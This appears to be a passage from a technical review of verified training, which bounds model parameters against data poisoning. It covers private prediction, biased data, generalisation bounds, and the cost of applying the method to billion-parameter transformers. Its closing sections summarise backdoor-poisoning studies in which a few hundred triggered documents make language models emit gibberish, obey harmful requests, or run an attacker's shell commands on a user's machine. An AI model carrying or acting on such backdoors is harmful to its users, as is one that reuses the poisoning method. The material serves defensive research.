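$A^n$ can't be computed exactly for a neural network, but parameter bounds are enough to bound the smooth sensitivity. Suppose AGT certifies that a label is stable under $n'$ replacements. Then every dataset up to $n'-1$ replacements away gives the same label as all its neighbours, so its local sensitivity is zero. The first $A^n$ that can be non-zero is $A^{n'}$, so $\mathrm{SS}^{\beta}\le e^{-\beta n'}$.

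With $\epsilon=2$ and $\beta=1/3$, a prediction that is stable at $n'=10$ has a smooth sensitivity of at most $e^{-10/3}\approx0.036$. The Cauchy scale is then $6\times0.036/2\approx0.11$, compared with a Laplace scale of 0.5. The table shows how this depends on $n'$. The last column gives the chance that the noise flips the label, which is 18.4% for the Laplace method.

| Certified budget $n'$ | Bound on smooth sensitivity | Cauchy scale | Chance of a flipped label |
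|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 44.7% |
| 5 | 0.189 | 0.57 | 27.0% |
| 6 | 0.135 | 0.41 | 21.7% |
| 7 | 0.097 | 0.29 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.11 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 0.0013 | 0.004 | 0.2% |

The new method has a larger noise scale when $n'$ is 5 or less. At 6 its scale is smaller, but it still flips more labels because the Cauchy distribution has heavy tails. It flips fewer labels only when $n'$ is at least 7. For other values of $\epsilon$, the Cauchy scale is smaller if $n'>6\ln6/\epsilon$, or about $10.75/\epsilon$. Stricter privacy therefore needs stronger certificates. At $\epsilon=0.2$, the certificate has to cover at least 54 replacements for the scale to be smaller.

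#### A gap in the privacy argument

Not every upper bound on the smooth sensitivity can be used to set the noise level, although Sosnin and colleagues write that any can. The noise level depends on the data, so it must change by a factor of at most $e^{\beta}$ between neighbouring datasets. The smooth sensitivity has this property, but an upper bound on it may not.

Suppose a service computes parameter bounds only for budgets of 20 and 50. There are two neighbouring datasets such that AGT certifies a query at 50 for the first but only up to 49 for the second. The service has no bounds for 49, so it falls back to 20 for the second dataset. With $\epsilon=2$, the chance of a flipped label is about 0.0000001 on the first dataset and 0.0024 on the second. The ratio is about 22,000, but privacy at this $\epsilon$ allows at most $e^2\approx7.4$.

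With plain intervals, computing bounds for every budget from 1 up to some maximum fixes the problem. Replacing one example then lowers the certified budget by at most one, because the rule for $n+1$ replacements already allows for any single swap followed by $n$ more, and wider parameter intervals never give narrower gradient intervals. Sosnin and colleagues used every budget from 1 to 15 in their half-moons test. Wicker and colleagues recommend fewer than ten well-chosen budgets, spaced more closely at the low end, which saves computation but leaves the gaps that cause the problem. Bounds that are not monotone in this way, such as those from a solver that runs out of time, would need a separate argument.

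A smaller problem is that the 2024 preprint has $e^{-2\beta k}$ where the later AGT paper has $e^{-\beta n'}$. The later formula is correct for a budget of replacements. If the experiments used the earlier one, they added too little noise for the stated $\epsilon$.

#### Results on three tasks

With that caveat, the reported gains are large. Sosnin and colleagues report accuracy close to that of the noise-free model at values of $\epsilon$ up to ten times smaller than the Laplace method needs.

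- Blobs consists of 3,000 points from two Gaussian clusters. Near the decision boundary, the sensitivity bound is close to 1 and the method gains nothing, but the bound falls exponentially with distance. Where the clusters overlap, a few people's data matter more and the bounds are looser.
- On OCTMNIST, the retinal scans, Wicker and colleagues fine-tuned only the dense layers, treating the 7,754 Drusen scans as private. For small budgets, well over 90% of test predictions were certified stable. Accuracy on the Drusen class ranged from about 60% to 86% depending on the clipping level, and stronger clipping gave more certificates and lower accuracy.
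- For the IMDB film reviews, they trained a network with 100 hidden units on GPT-2 features of 40,000 reviews. Accuracy reached nearly 80%, with some predictions certified at budgets of up to 50. The certificates weakened as training went on, so stopping early improved privacy. A run took 55 seconds, compared with 25 without bounds.

The comparison is with a single model and Laplace noise, which is a weak baseline. Earlier studies had found that private training usually gives better accuracy than private prediction, and beating the Laplace method doesn't show whether this is still true. Private prediction also adds to the privacy loss with every answer. If a service answers 100 queries with $\epsilon=2$ each, simple addition gives $\epsilon=200$ in total, whereas a privately trained model can answer any number of queries with no further privacy loss.

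In their 2026 paper on private learning, Ghitu and Wicker try to remove both limitations. They first extend the method to regression, where the output is a number, so the bound on the sensitivity has to measure how far the output can move, not just whether a label stays the same. On California house prices, they report improvements of several orders of magnitude over PATE, which aggregates the predictions of many models trained on separate parts of the data. They then treat the parameters as the output of a regression. Their algorithm, Abstract Gradient Sampling, bounds how far one person's data can move each update and calibrates the training noise to that bound.

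For small $\epsilon$, this algorithm did significantly better on MNIST and IMDB than DP-SGD, the standard private training method. But both methods used the same batch size and learning rate, and DP-SGD might do better with settings chosen for it. Ghitu and Wicker also acknowledge that their bounds apply to fewer kinds of model.

### Biased data

Training data can be flawed without an attacker. A bank's records may list some repaid loans as defaults, mostly for customers from one neighbourhood, or they may contain hardly any customers from that neighbourhood. Parameter bounds can cover both problems if we describe each one as a perturbation model.

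Mislabelling is a restricted label attack, and the restrictions make the bounds tighter. Suppose each batch has 1,000 loans, and up to 20 loans from the neighbourhood were recorded as defaults but were really repaid. In logistic regression with repayment as class 1, correcting a label from 0 to 1 lowers that loan's gradient for the bias term by 1, so the batch's average gradient can fall by up to 0.02 but can't rise. If any 20 labels could flip in either direction, the average could rise or fall by up to 0.02, a range twice as wide. The update rule for bounded changes stays the same, except that every record outside the group gets an increment of zero.

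The mental-health answers in the survey that Lorenz and colleagues used to test MIBP-Cert had the same one-sided kind of error.

Missing records are harder to handle. They need the rule for additions, as when an attacker deletes examples before the defender sees the data. In the running example, with gradients of 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.5 and a clipping level of 1, one missing record puts the average between $(1-1)/5=0$ and $(1+1)/5=0.4$. This is narrower than the interval for one replacement, $[-0.125,0.525]$, but bias rarely involves just one record. If a group has 100 records out of 10,000 and should have 1,000, the budget has to be 900. Even when training uses the whole dataset at every step, the missing records alone make the interval for the average gradient $2\times900\kappa/10{,}900\approx0.17\kappa$ wide at each step. Knowing the plausible range of the missing customers' incomes and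 loan sizes could let the bank use a narrower interval than $[-\kappa,\kappa]$ for their gradients, just as limits on pixel values do for inserted images.

The score $J$ can also measure unfairness. Suppose the parameter bounds imply that accuracy is between 90% and 97% for one group and between 80% and 92% for another. Then no dataset in the perturbation model can produce a gap of more than 17 points in the first group's favour. The true worst gap is probably smaller, because the two extremes may come from different models.

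### How well a model will do on new data

Uniform stability bounds the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's average loss on new data and on its training data. The constants in this bound are hard to find for neural networks, so Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker replace them with AGT's parameter bounds.

Swapping one training example for a fresh one connects stability to the gap. A model's loss on a training example may be low only because the model has seen that example. The model trained after the swap has not seen it, so that model's loss on the example minus the original model's loss measures the benefit of having seen it. Averaged over datasets and examples, this difference equals the expected gap.

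AGT can bound the difference for the dataset we have. We compute parameter bounds for one replacement, pass a test example through them, and take the width of the resulting interval for the loss. But the expected gap is an average over all the datasets we might have drawn, and a single dataset could be unusually stable. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker solve this with the idea behind smooth sensitivity. If $U_k$ bounds the effect of one replacement on every dataset within $k$ replacements of ours, they define

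$$B=\max_{0\le k\le N}U_k\,e^{-\beta k}.$$

To get $U_k$, they use parameter bounds for $k+1$ replacements, because a dataset $k$ replacements away and all its neighbours lie within that distance.

The exact quantity that $B$ bounds changes by a factor of at most $e^{\beta}$ when we replace one example. A function that depends so little on any single example is unlikely to be far from its typical value, which gives

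$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;B\cdot\exp\Big(\beta\sqrt{\tfrac N2\ln\tfrac1\delta}+\tfrac{N\beta^2}{8}\Big)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\beta=1/\sqrt N$ and $\delta=0.05$, the correction factor is about 3.9 for any size of dataset.

Here the computed $B$ doesn't have to be smooth itself, as Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker point out, because the inequality holds for any number above the exact quantity. But in private prediction, the computed number sets the noise that users can observe, so that number must not change abruptly.

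As a made-up example, let $N=10{,}000$ and $\beta=0.01$, and suppose that one replacement changes the loss by at most $0.001(k+1)$ on datasets within $k$ replacements of ours. The bound for our own dataset is then 0.001. The maximum over $k$ is about 0.037, at $k=99$, and the correction raises the final bound on the gap to 0.14. Classical uniform stability, where it applies, would give 0.001. If the effect grows linearly with $k$ like this, the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$ instead of $1/N$.

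The method also needs a limit on the loss over every dataset of size $N$, because the bounds for large $k$ may be useless. Clipping provides this limit. In one set of half-moons experiments, training took 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.05 and a clipping level of 0.1, so no dataset could move any parameter by more than 1. For bounded inputs, the loss then has a finite range $M$.

Parameter bounds for a few budgets are enough for a sound result, because bounds for 100 replacements also hold for 50. Beyond the largest budget, the algorithm uses $M$. In the made-up case with $M=5$, stopping at a budget of 500 leaves a term of $5e^{-5}\approx0.034$, which doesn't affect the maximum. Stopping at 200 leaves $5e^{-2}\approx0.68$, which makes the bound useless. AGT therefore has to give informative bounds at several times $\sqrt N$ replacements, or 5% of the data in this case.

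Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter than those from other sound methods. On half-moons, their bounds were about as tight as numerical estimates without guarantees, one of which repeatedly fell below the true gap. They also tested small networks that told odd digits from even ones, and classifiers on top of a frozen image network that separated animals from other objects in ImageNet photographs. The largest models were the language models Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, which have roughly one to two billion parameters. All three stayed frozen while a small classifier learned to detect hate speech from their features. The bounds were looser for deeper trained networks and tighter with stronger clipping.

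A model can have a tight bound on its generalisation gap and still perform poorly. If clipping is strong enough, no dataset can move the model far from its random starting point, so its loss will be high and nearly the same on training data and new data. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also warn against choosing training settings by minimising the bound, because a setting may lower the bound by reducing AGT's over-approximation without making the model generalise any better.

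The guarantee covers the expected gap, averaged over datasets, not the gap of the particular model a company wants to deploy. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also sketch a bound for the particular model, but call it considerably looser. It multiplies the largest possible change in the loss between any two datasets by $1+\sqrt{2N\ln(1/\delta)}$, which is about 246 for 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$. Even if replacing the whole dataset could change the loss by at most 0.01, the bound on the gap would be about 2.5.

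## What the method would require on a large transformer

The language models stayed frozen in the hate-speech experiments, so AGT was not used to bound the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. Sosnin and colleagues say their techniques apply to any first-order training method, but they work out the details for feed-forward ReLU networks and plain gradient descent. A transformer adds attention and layer normalisation, and engineers usually train it with Adam, an optimiser that rescales every update. The calculations below apply the interval rules to these operations. Any result given without a named paper is an inference, not a published finding.

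The illustrations use one hypothetical training run. The model has a billion parameters in 24 blocks, with 2,048 activations per token. Training takes 100,000 steps, each on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 210 billion tokens. Each training example is a whole sequence, because attention lets each token affect the gradients of the others. The attacker replaces sequences, because words can't be changed by tiny numerical amounts.

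### Attention

Attention multiplies each token's activations by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query $q$ and the other's key $k$, divided by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the dimension of $q$ and $k$. A softmax turns one token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

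Queries and keys both depend on uncertain weights, so every attention score is a dot product of two uncertain vectors. Suppose each entry of these vectors is $\pm1$ in the clean model and has an interval of radius $r$. Each of the $d$ products then has radius $2r+r^2$, and the score, after division by $\sqrt d$, has radius $\sqrt d\,(2r+r^2)$. The table uses $d=64$ and clean scores of zero, so each of the 2,048 true attention weights is about 0.0005.

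| Radius of query and key entries | Radius of each score | Upper limit on each attention weight | Sum of the upper limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.0007 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.68 | 0.014 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 10 | almost 1 | 2,048 |

If every value in an attention head is 1, the head's output is exactly 1 whatever the attention weights are. With a radius of 0.1 on the query and key entries, interval arithmetic bounds the output only to $[0.035, 28]$. It doesn't take much poison to reach that radius, because each query entry sums 2,048 products. If the activations are $\pm1$, a radius of 0.00005 in the query matrix's weights is enough.

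To find the largest possible output in the forward pass, we set every attention weight to its lower limit and give the remaining weight to the tokens with the largest values, up to their upper limits. The weights then add up to 1, so the output can't exceed the largest value. This calculation sorts tokens instead of multiplying matrices, so it would run more slowly on a GPU.

The backward pass needs a similar fix. If $a_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$ and $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to it, the derivative with respect to the score is $a_i(g_i-\sum_j a_jg_j)$. With every $g_i$ in $[-1,1]$ and no useful limits on the attention weights, each score derivative can be as large as 0.5. If 2,048 of them are multiplied by key entries in $[-1,1]$ and bounded separately, the bound on their sum is 1,024. But the sum is the attention-weighted covariance between the $g_i$ and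 the key entries, which can't exceed 1. A transformer version of AGT would therefore need rules for bounding combinations of operations, as well as an interval version of each one.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales a token's activations to a standard size. A common version divides each activation $x_i$ by the root mean square of all $D$ activations:

$$\bar x_i=\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac1D\sum_j x_j^2+\varepsilon}}.$$

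The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Sosnin and colleagues leave division out of their interval operations because their networks don't need it, and they note that it causes trouble when the divisor's interval contains zero.

If every activation is $\pm1$ with radius 0.1, the divisor lies between about 0.9 and 1.1, so dividing the intervals puts a normalised activation of 1 in $[0.82,1.22]$. With radius 0.5 the range is $[0.33,3]$. With radius 1, every activation could be zero, so only $\varepsilon$ keeps the divisor above zero, and for $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ the upper limit is about 630. No true output can exceed $\sqrt D\approx45$, because $x_i$ also appears in the divisor. A rule that moves $x_i$ to its upper limit and all the others as close to zero as possible gives this tighter limit.

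Normalisation prevents unlimited growth in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the gradient contains a factor of one over the normalisation divisor, and this factor can be as large as $1/\sqrt{10^{-5}}\approx316$. With two normalisations in each of 24 blocks, these factors could multiply to about $10^{120}$. Residual connections, which let activations bypass each block, don't remove this path from the bound. If the method clips each gradient entry to $[-\kappa,\kappa]$, that cap would be the only useful limit left.

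### Adam

Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient $g$ and of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,$$

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. The usual settings are $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$.

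Intervals for $m$ and $v$ are easy to compute, but dividing $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$ using only those intervals loses the information that both come from the same gradients. If the gradient is known only to lie in $[0.0005,0.0015]$ at every step, the quotient can be anywhere in $[0.33,3]$. With the same interval, a plain gradient descent update would be uncertain by 50% either way. If the gradient's interval always contains zero, the lower limit on $v$ is zero, and an upper limit of 0.001 on the gradient allows an update of 100,000 times the learning rate.

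The true update can't be that large. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\frac{|\hat m_t|}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}}\le\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)(1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2)}}\approx7.3$$

for any sequence of gradients. An interval version of Adam could apply this cap at every step.

Even with the cap, Adam weakens AGT's main defence against a small number of poisoned examples, which is to dilute them in large batches. Larger batches narrow the parameter intervals under plain gradient descent, but under Adam they help only if they keep the interval for a parameter's average gradient away from zero. Suppose that this gradient interval contains both $c$ and $-c$ at every step. The bounds must then allow for a run in which the gradient is always $c$. In such a run, Adam moves the parameter by about $\alpha$ per step, however small $c$ is, as long as it is well above $\varepsilon$. The opposite run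 moves it the other way, so after $T$ steps the parameter's interval is at least about $2\alpha T$ wide. An average learning rate of 0.00015 over 100,000 steps would give a width of 30, whereas transformer weights often start at around 0.02.

### Memory and time

Ordinary training never stores a separate gradient for each example, because one matrix product gives their sum. The aggregation rules need an interval for every parameter in every example's gradient. With a billion parameters and 1,024 sequences, the interval endpoints come to about two trillion numbers, or 8.2 terabytes at four bytes each.

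The program can avoid storing all the limits by keeping running sums and the $n$ most extreme limits on each side. The table includes the model, its average gradient, its parameter bounds, and these sums and limits, but not the activations or the gradient interval being processed.

| Method | Numbers per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 2 | 8 GB |
| Bounds, $n=1$ | 8 | 32 GB |
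| Bounds, $n=10$ | 26 | 104 GB |
| Bounds, $n=100$ | 206 | 824 GB |
| Bounds, storing all examples | 2,052 | 8.2 TB |

For replacement attacks, a looser rule needs no lists. The $n$ gradients that the attacker removes can't be below $-\kappa$ each, so

$$\Delta\theta_U\le\frac1b\Big(\sum_{i=1}^b\delta_U^{(i)}+2n\kappa\Big),$$

and the lower limit is the mirror image. This takes six numbers per parameter, or 24 GB, for any budget. The cost is that poisoning adds $4n\kappa/b$ to the width at every step, which is twice the minimum under the exact rule.

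The program must still form each example's gradient interval before clipping it, so 8.2 TB pass through memory per batch, compared with 4 GB for an ordinary gradient. Computation grows by a smaller factor. IBP takes up to four times as much computation as ordinary training, so training the model and computing the bounds together takes up to about five times as much. CROWN would be impractical because, for a feed-forward network with 24 layers of 2,048 units, it needs about 49,000 times as much computation as IBP, ignoring constants.

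### Solver-based bounds

Sosnin and colleagues work out how the size of their optimisation programs grows for a feed-forward network with $L$ layers of $W$ units, trained for $T$ steps on batches of $B$ examples. The dataset has $N$ examples with $M$ features each. The entries are orders of growth, so they omit constant factors.

| Version | Binary variables | Continuous variables | Quadratic constraints |
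|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | $WLBT+N$ | $W^2LT+WLBT+NM$ | $W^2LT+WLBT$ |
| Products relaxed | $WLBT+N$ | $W^2LBT+NM$ | 0 |
| Binaries relaxed | 0 | $W^2LT+WLBT+NM$ | $W^2LT+WLBT$ |
| Both relaxed | 0 | $W^2LBT+NM$ | 0 |

If we ignore attention and treat each token as an example that passes through 24 layers of 2,048 units, these counts give the made-up run about $10^{11}$ binary variables for a single step and $10^{16}$ for the whole run. Relaxing everything to a linear program removes the binary variables but needs about $2\times10^{14}$ continuous variables for one step. By the same kind of count, the half-moons program that took 54 minutes to solve exactly had roughly a thousand binary variables.

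An exact program would also need a different kind of solver, because attention uses softmax, the same function that prevents us from writing cross-entropy in the quadratic format. Normalisation and Adam are easier, because we can write a square root $r=\sqrt v$ as $r^2=v$ with $r\ge0$, and a quotient $u=m/r$ as $ur=m$. In their paper on exact certification, Sosnin and colleagues say that the framework can include Adam through extra state variables, though this makes the program larger.

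Sosnin and colleagues also suggest bounding each training example's gradient separately, which gives many small programs that can run in parallel, but they leave this to future work. This approach needs two programs per parameter and example, so one step of the made-up run would need about two trillion. At a millisecond each, they would take about 65 years of processor time.

### How loose the bounds would be

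Even if the bounds could be computed, a wide layer would amplify them. Suppose a unit has $d$ incoming weights and an input $x$ with entries of $\pm1$. Its output can move by up to $r\|x\|_1=rd$ if the weights lie in a box of radius $r$, but only by up to $R\|x\|_2=R\sqrt d$ if they lie in a ball of radius $R$. The table sets both $r$ and $R$ to 0.01, so the box is the smallest one that contains the ball. The typical clean output assumes weights of size 0.02 with random signs.

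| Incoming weights | Typical clean output | Error with a ball | Error with a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| 2,048 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 20 |
| 16,384 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 164 |

The ball's error stays at half the typical output, while the box's error grows from 4 times the output to 64 times. A box this size isn't unrealistic for a long run. Take plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a clipping level of 0.001, and let the attacker replace one sequence in each batch. The minimum width for replacement attacks is then

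$$\frac{2\alpha Tn\kappa}{b}=\frac{2\times0.1\times100{,}000\times1\times0.001}{1{,}024}\approx0.02.$$

Every weight therefore has a radius of at least about 0.01, and a single layer with 2,048 inputs has an error about 22 times its typical output. This calculation assumes perfect bounds on the clean gradients and leaves out the widening from attention, normalisation and earlier layers.

The learning rate and clipping level are made up, but the comparison with the clean training run doesn't depend on the learning rate. If a parameter's average gradient over the whole run is $\bar g$, training moves it by $\alpha T|\bar g|$, and the minimum width is

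$$\frac{2n}{b}\cdot\frac{\kappa}{|\bar g|}$$

times this distance. With one replacement among 1,024 sequences, the two are equal when $\kappa$ is 512 times $|\bar g|$. Such a ratio is plausible late in training, when the gradients of individual examples mostly cancel. Stronger clipping would reduce the ratio but distort the updates more.

If the locations of the poison are unknown, this certificate covers one sequence out of 102 million. But if 1,000 poisoned sequences are spread at random over a single pass, the chance that any batch contains more than three is about 0.00004. Setting $n=3$ would therefore cover them with high probability, though this would raise the minimum width to 0.06.

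Larger batches would also help. Reducing the one-layer error by a factor of about 220, to a tenth of the typical output, requires batches about 15 times as large. The same data would then give about 6,700 steps instead of 100,000.

### The largest certificates so far

The largest models with useful parameter bounds seem to have at most a few hundred thousand trained parameters. In Sosnin and colleagues' steering experiment, the trained dense layers probably hold between 100,000 and 400,000 parameters, depending on the output size of the frozen layers, and training took at most eight steps. The retinal classifier may have a similar number of trained parameters if its 100-unit layer was trained, and its training took about 34 steps.

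The film-review classifier has 768 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, which gives 77,001 parameters. Sosnin and colleagues list a batch size of 100,000 for this experiment, but the dataset has only 40,000 reviews, so each of the three epochs was probably a single gradient step.

Longer runs have used smaller models or weaker attacks. FullCert trained digit classifiers for up to about 9,900 steps, but their certified accuracy was only slightly better than guessing, and the guarantee covered only tiny changes to each pixel.

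The household electricity network has 651 parameters and trained for 205 steps in its main configuration. The experiments also used batches as small as 100, which would mean 20,493 steps in one pass through the data, but Sosnin and colleagues report only that larger batches gave tighter bounds. The earlier of their two papers lists a learning rate decay factor of 0.2, and the later one lists no decay. Without decay, the informative bounds would be a considerably stronger result, because the learning rates would add up to much more.

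## Whether verified training can give guarantees for frontier models

Useful parameter bounds exist only for models with at most a few hundred thousand trained parameters, while frontier language models have billions. Researchers disagree about whether formal methods, which mathematically prove properties of a system, can ever work on systems of that size. Most of the debate is about deployed AI systems, so only part of it applies to training.

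### The dispute over formal guarantees

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't show that a powerful AI system is safe. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults, may miss some, and an attacker could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. They want developers of dangerous AI systems to supply similar guarantees, based on a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings) and a safety specification that defines acceptable effects. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

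In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. But by one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, and the tool covered none of the rest. Dickson expects no "strong proofs or formal guarantees" for threats that are hard to model, which he thinks include most of the serious ones. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't misinform anyone, for example, a developer would have to predict where the answer ends up and who reads it.

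Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular software-testing library and likes formal verification, but in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* he says he thinks "model weights are just completely intractable to reason about". Even a few billion parameters are far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, largely agrees with him on this point. She writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach does "not seek to make guarantees about large AI models". It checks what the AI proposes to do before it takes effect, and she doesn't think it suits chatbots. In a comment on her post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, mentions intervals, zonotopes and polyhedra as ways to verify small networks, and agrees that they are unlikely to be practical for transformers. He prefers a "gatekeeper", a simple program that lets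 an action through only if the AI supplies a valid proof that the action meets the specification.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work along these lines. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he dropped a plan to fund specialised AI systems because general models were improving faster than he had expected. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million into verification tools, and its first application is cybersecurity.

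The best-known advocates of formal guarantees do not promise to bound the weights of a transformer, but Dickson's objections to such guarantees apply less to verified training than to most proposals. A training run is itself a computation on symbols, and the theorem about parameter bounds only compares the models that different datasets would produce, so it needs neither a model of the world nor a definition of harm. Dickson's doubts about size, and about whether the guarantee covers anything that matters, still apply.

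### Can anyone compute the bounds?

Verified training with plain intervals can probably give guarantees for frontier models, since it needs only a few times the computation and memory of ordinary training. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore too pessimistic about these requirements for intervals, though he is right about solvers.

His point about rounding is harder to dismiss. He warns that conclusions which treat a computer's floating-point numbers as real numbers will be irrelevant. The effect is probably negligible for small networks, but developers often train large models in a 16-bit format that can round each number by up to 0.4%. For example, a unit that adds up 2,048 activations of ±1 with weights of 0.02 typically has an output of about 0.9. If rounding can shift every activation by 0.4%, sound interval arithmetic has to allow for an error of 0.16, or 18% of that output, in one layer, even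 without poisoned data. The actual errors mostly cancel, but intervals can't represent that cancellation.

Exact verification is still slow even at test time, when a network's weights are fixed. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), Konstantin Kaulen contributes a benchmark of six image classifiers that he and his colleagues trained to be easy to certify, yet he describes complete verification of such models as a major bottleneck. To choose test cases, he ran a leading verifier on 10,000 properties per model with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, which could take up to 116 days of solver time for a single small network. Verifying a training run adds uncertainty in every weight at every step.

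AI could take over some of the search. Ammann describes neural certificates, mathematical objects that an AI finds and a small, trusted program can check with much less computation. The function $\lambda$ that Bose and colleagues used to bound an attacker's long-run harm is such a certificate, and a neural network could represent a far more expressive $\lambda$ than their quadratic one. But checking their inequality requires taking a maximum over all possible parameters, which is itself a huge verification problem for a billion-parameter model. Models of that size would need a form of certificate that avoids this maximization.

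### Would the bounds be tight enough?

In the hypothetical billion-parameter run with batches of 1,024 sequences, the unavoidable width from one replacement per batch was enough to give a single wide layer an error about 22 times its typical output. In their work on exact certification, Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that relaxed methods can give "vacuous or overly conservative bounds".

The more hopeful precedent is certified training, the technique behind Kaulen's classifiers. Engineers design the training so that the finished network's test-time bounds are tight. An equivalent for poisoning would choose the batch size, clipping and number of steps to suit the bounds. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that already has some of the right features, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google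 clipped every sequence's gradient and averaged over batches of about 518,000 sequences, because large batches reduce the effect of the noise that private training adds.

Using that batch size in the hypothetical run, with everything else the same, reduces the error due to the unavoidable width from 22 times the layer's typical output to about 4% of it. But this takes an enormous amount of computation. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens over 100,000 steps, counting repeats, which is about 2,650 times what the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends.

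The calculation also leaves out the growth from drawing a new box at every step, which can accumulate over 100,000 steps. A procedure built for verification would need far fewer steps, or a shape that shrinks when training contracts. Nobody has shown either for a transformer. In a reply to Ammann, a commenter who appears to be Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations of this kind can be informative, and adds that he would love to see a demonstration and lose his bet. He was writing about world models, but nobody has produced such a demonstration for the training of large networks either.

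### How many documents an attacker needs

The budget $n$ has to match what attackers can do, and the best evidence on this comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly on 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

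The experiment covered 72 models, with three random seeds for each setting. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Crowding many poisoned examples into each batch made them less effective, and they suggest that a model needs a certain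 number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. If so, an attacker does better by spreading the poison thinly over many batches, which a small per-batch budget allows.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the realistic training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer's command line. When the trigger appeared, the agents ran the attacker's command on the user's machine. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model did so about 92% of the time. The attack succeeded more often on larger models, and it sometimes succeeded even when only 0.0005% of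 the data was poisoned.

Hu and colleagues' result is not quite a replication, because they express the poison as a share of the data. No independent group seems to have published a direct test of the near-constant number of poisoned samples. Still, Hu and colleagues' lowest poisoning rate is only about three times the share that was enough to backdoor Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model.

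### What this implies for the budget

If the required number of documents stays near 250, defenders should state $n$ as a count, not a percentage. On a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, a guarantee against poisoning of 0.0001% of the data covers 10 million tokens, about 24 times what the attack used, even though the percentage makes it sound very weak.

A constant number of poisoned sequences helps the defender in one way, because they make up a smaller share of each batch as batches grow. Suppose 250 poisoned sequences are scattered at random among the 102 million of the hypothetical run. The chance that any of the 100,000 batches contains more than two is about 0.03%, so a budget of $n=2$ per batch is nearly always enough. However, the interval rules renew this budget at every step, so they allow for an attacker with 200,000 poisoned sequences, 800 times the actual number, who could certainly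 plant a backdoor. A useful method would have to track the budget over the whole run, as the solver-based programs do.

The experiments also limit what anyone can prove. Because 250 poisoned documents make these models produce gibberish after a trigger, no sound method, however tight, can certify an ordinary training run at $n=250$ for prompts that contain the trigger. Developers would have to change training so that the attack fails before any method could certify it.

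An attacker could poison more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a common pretraining dataset. In the hypothetical run, that share would be about 276,000 sequences. If they were spread at random, $n$ would have to be 15 per batch to cover every batch with more than 99% probability.

Developers usually pack text documents end to end and cut the stream into sequences of equal length, which creates a further difficulty. If an attacker inserts one document, every later cut may shift, changing nearly every later sequence. A budget of $n$ changed sequences then does not cover even one inserted document. Packing documents in small independent groups would confine the change to one group.

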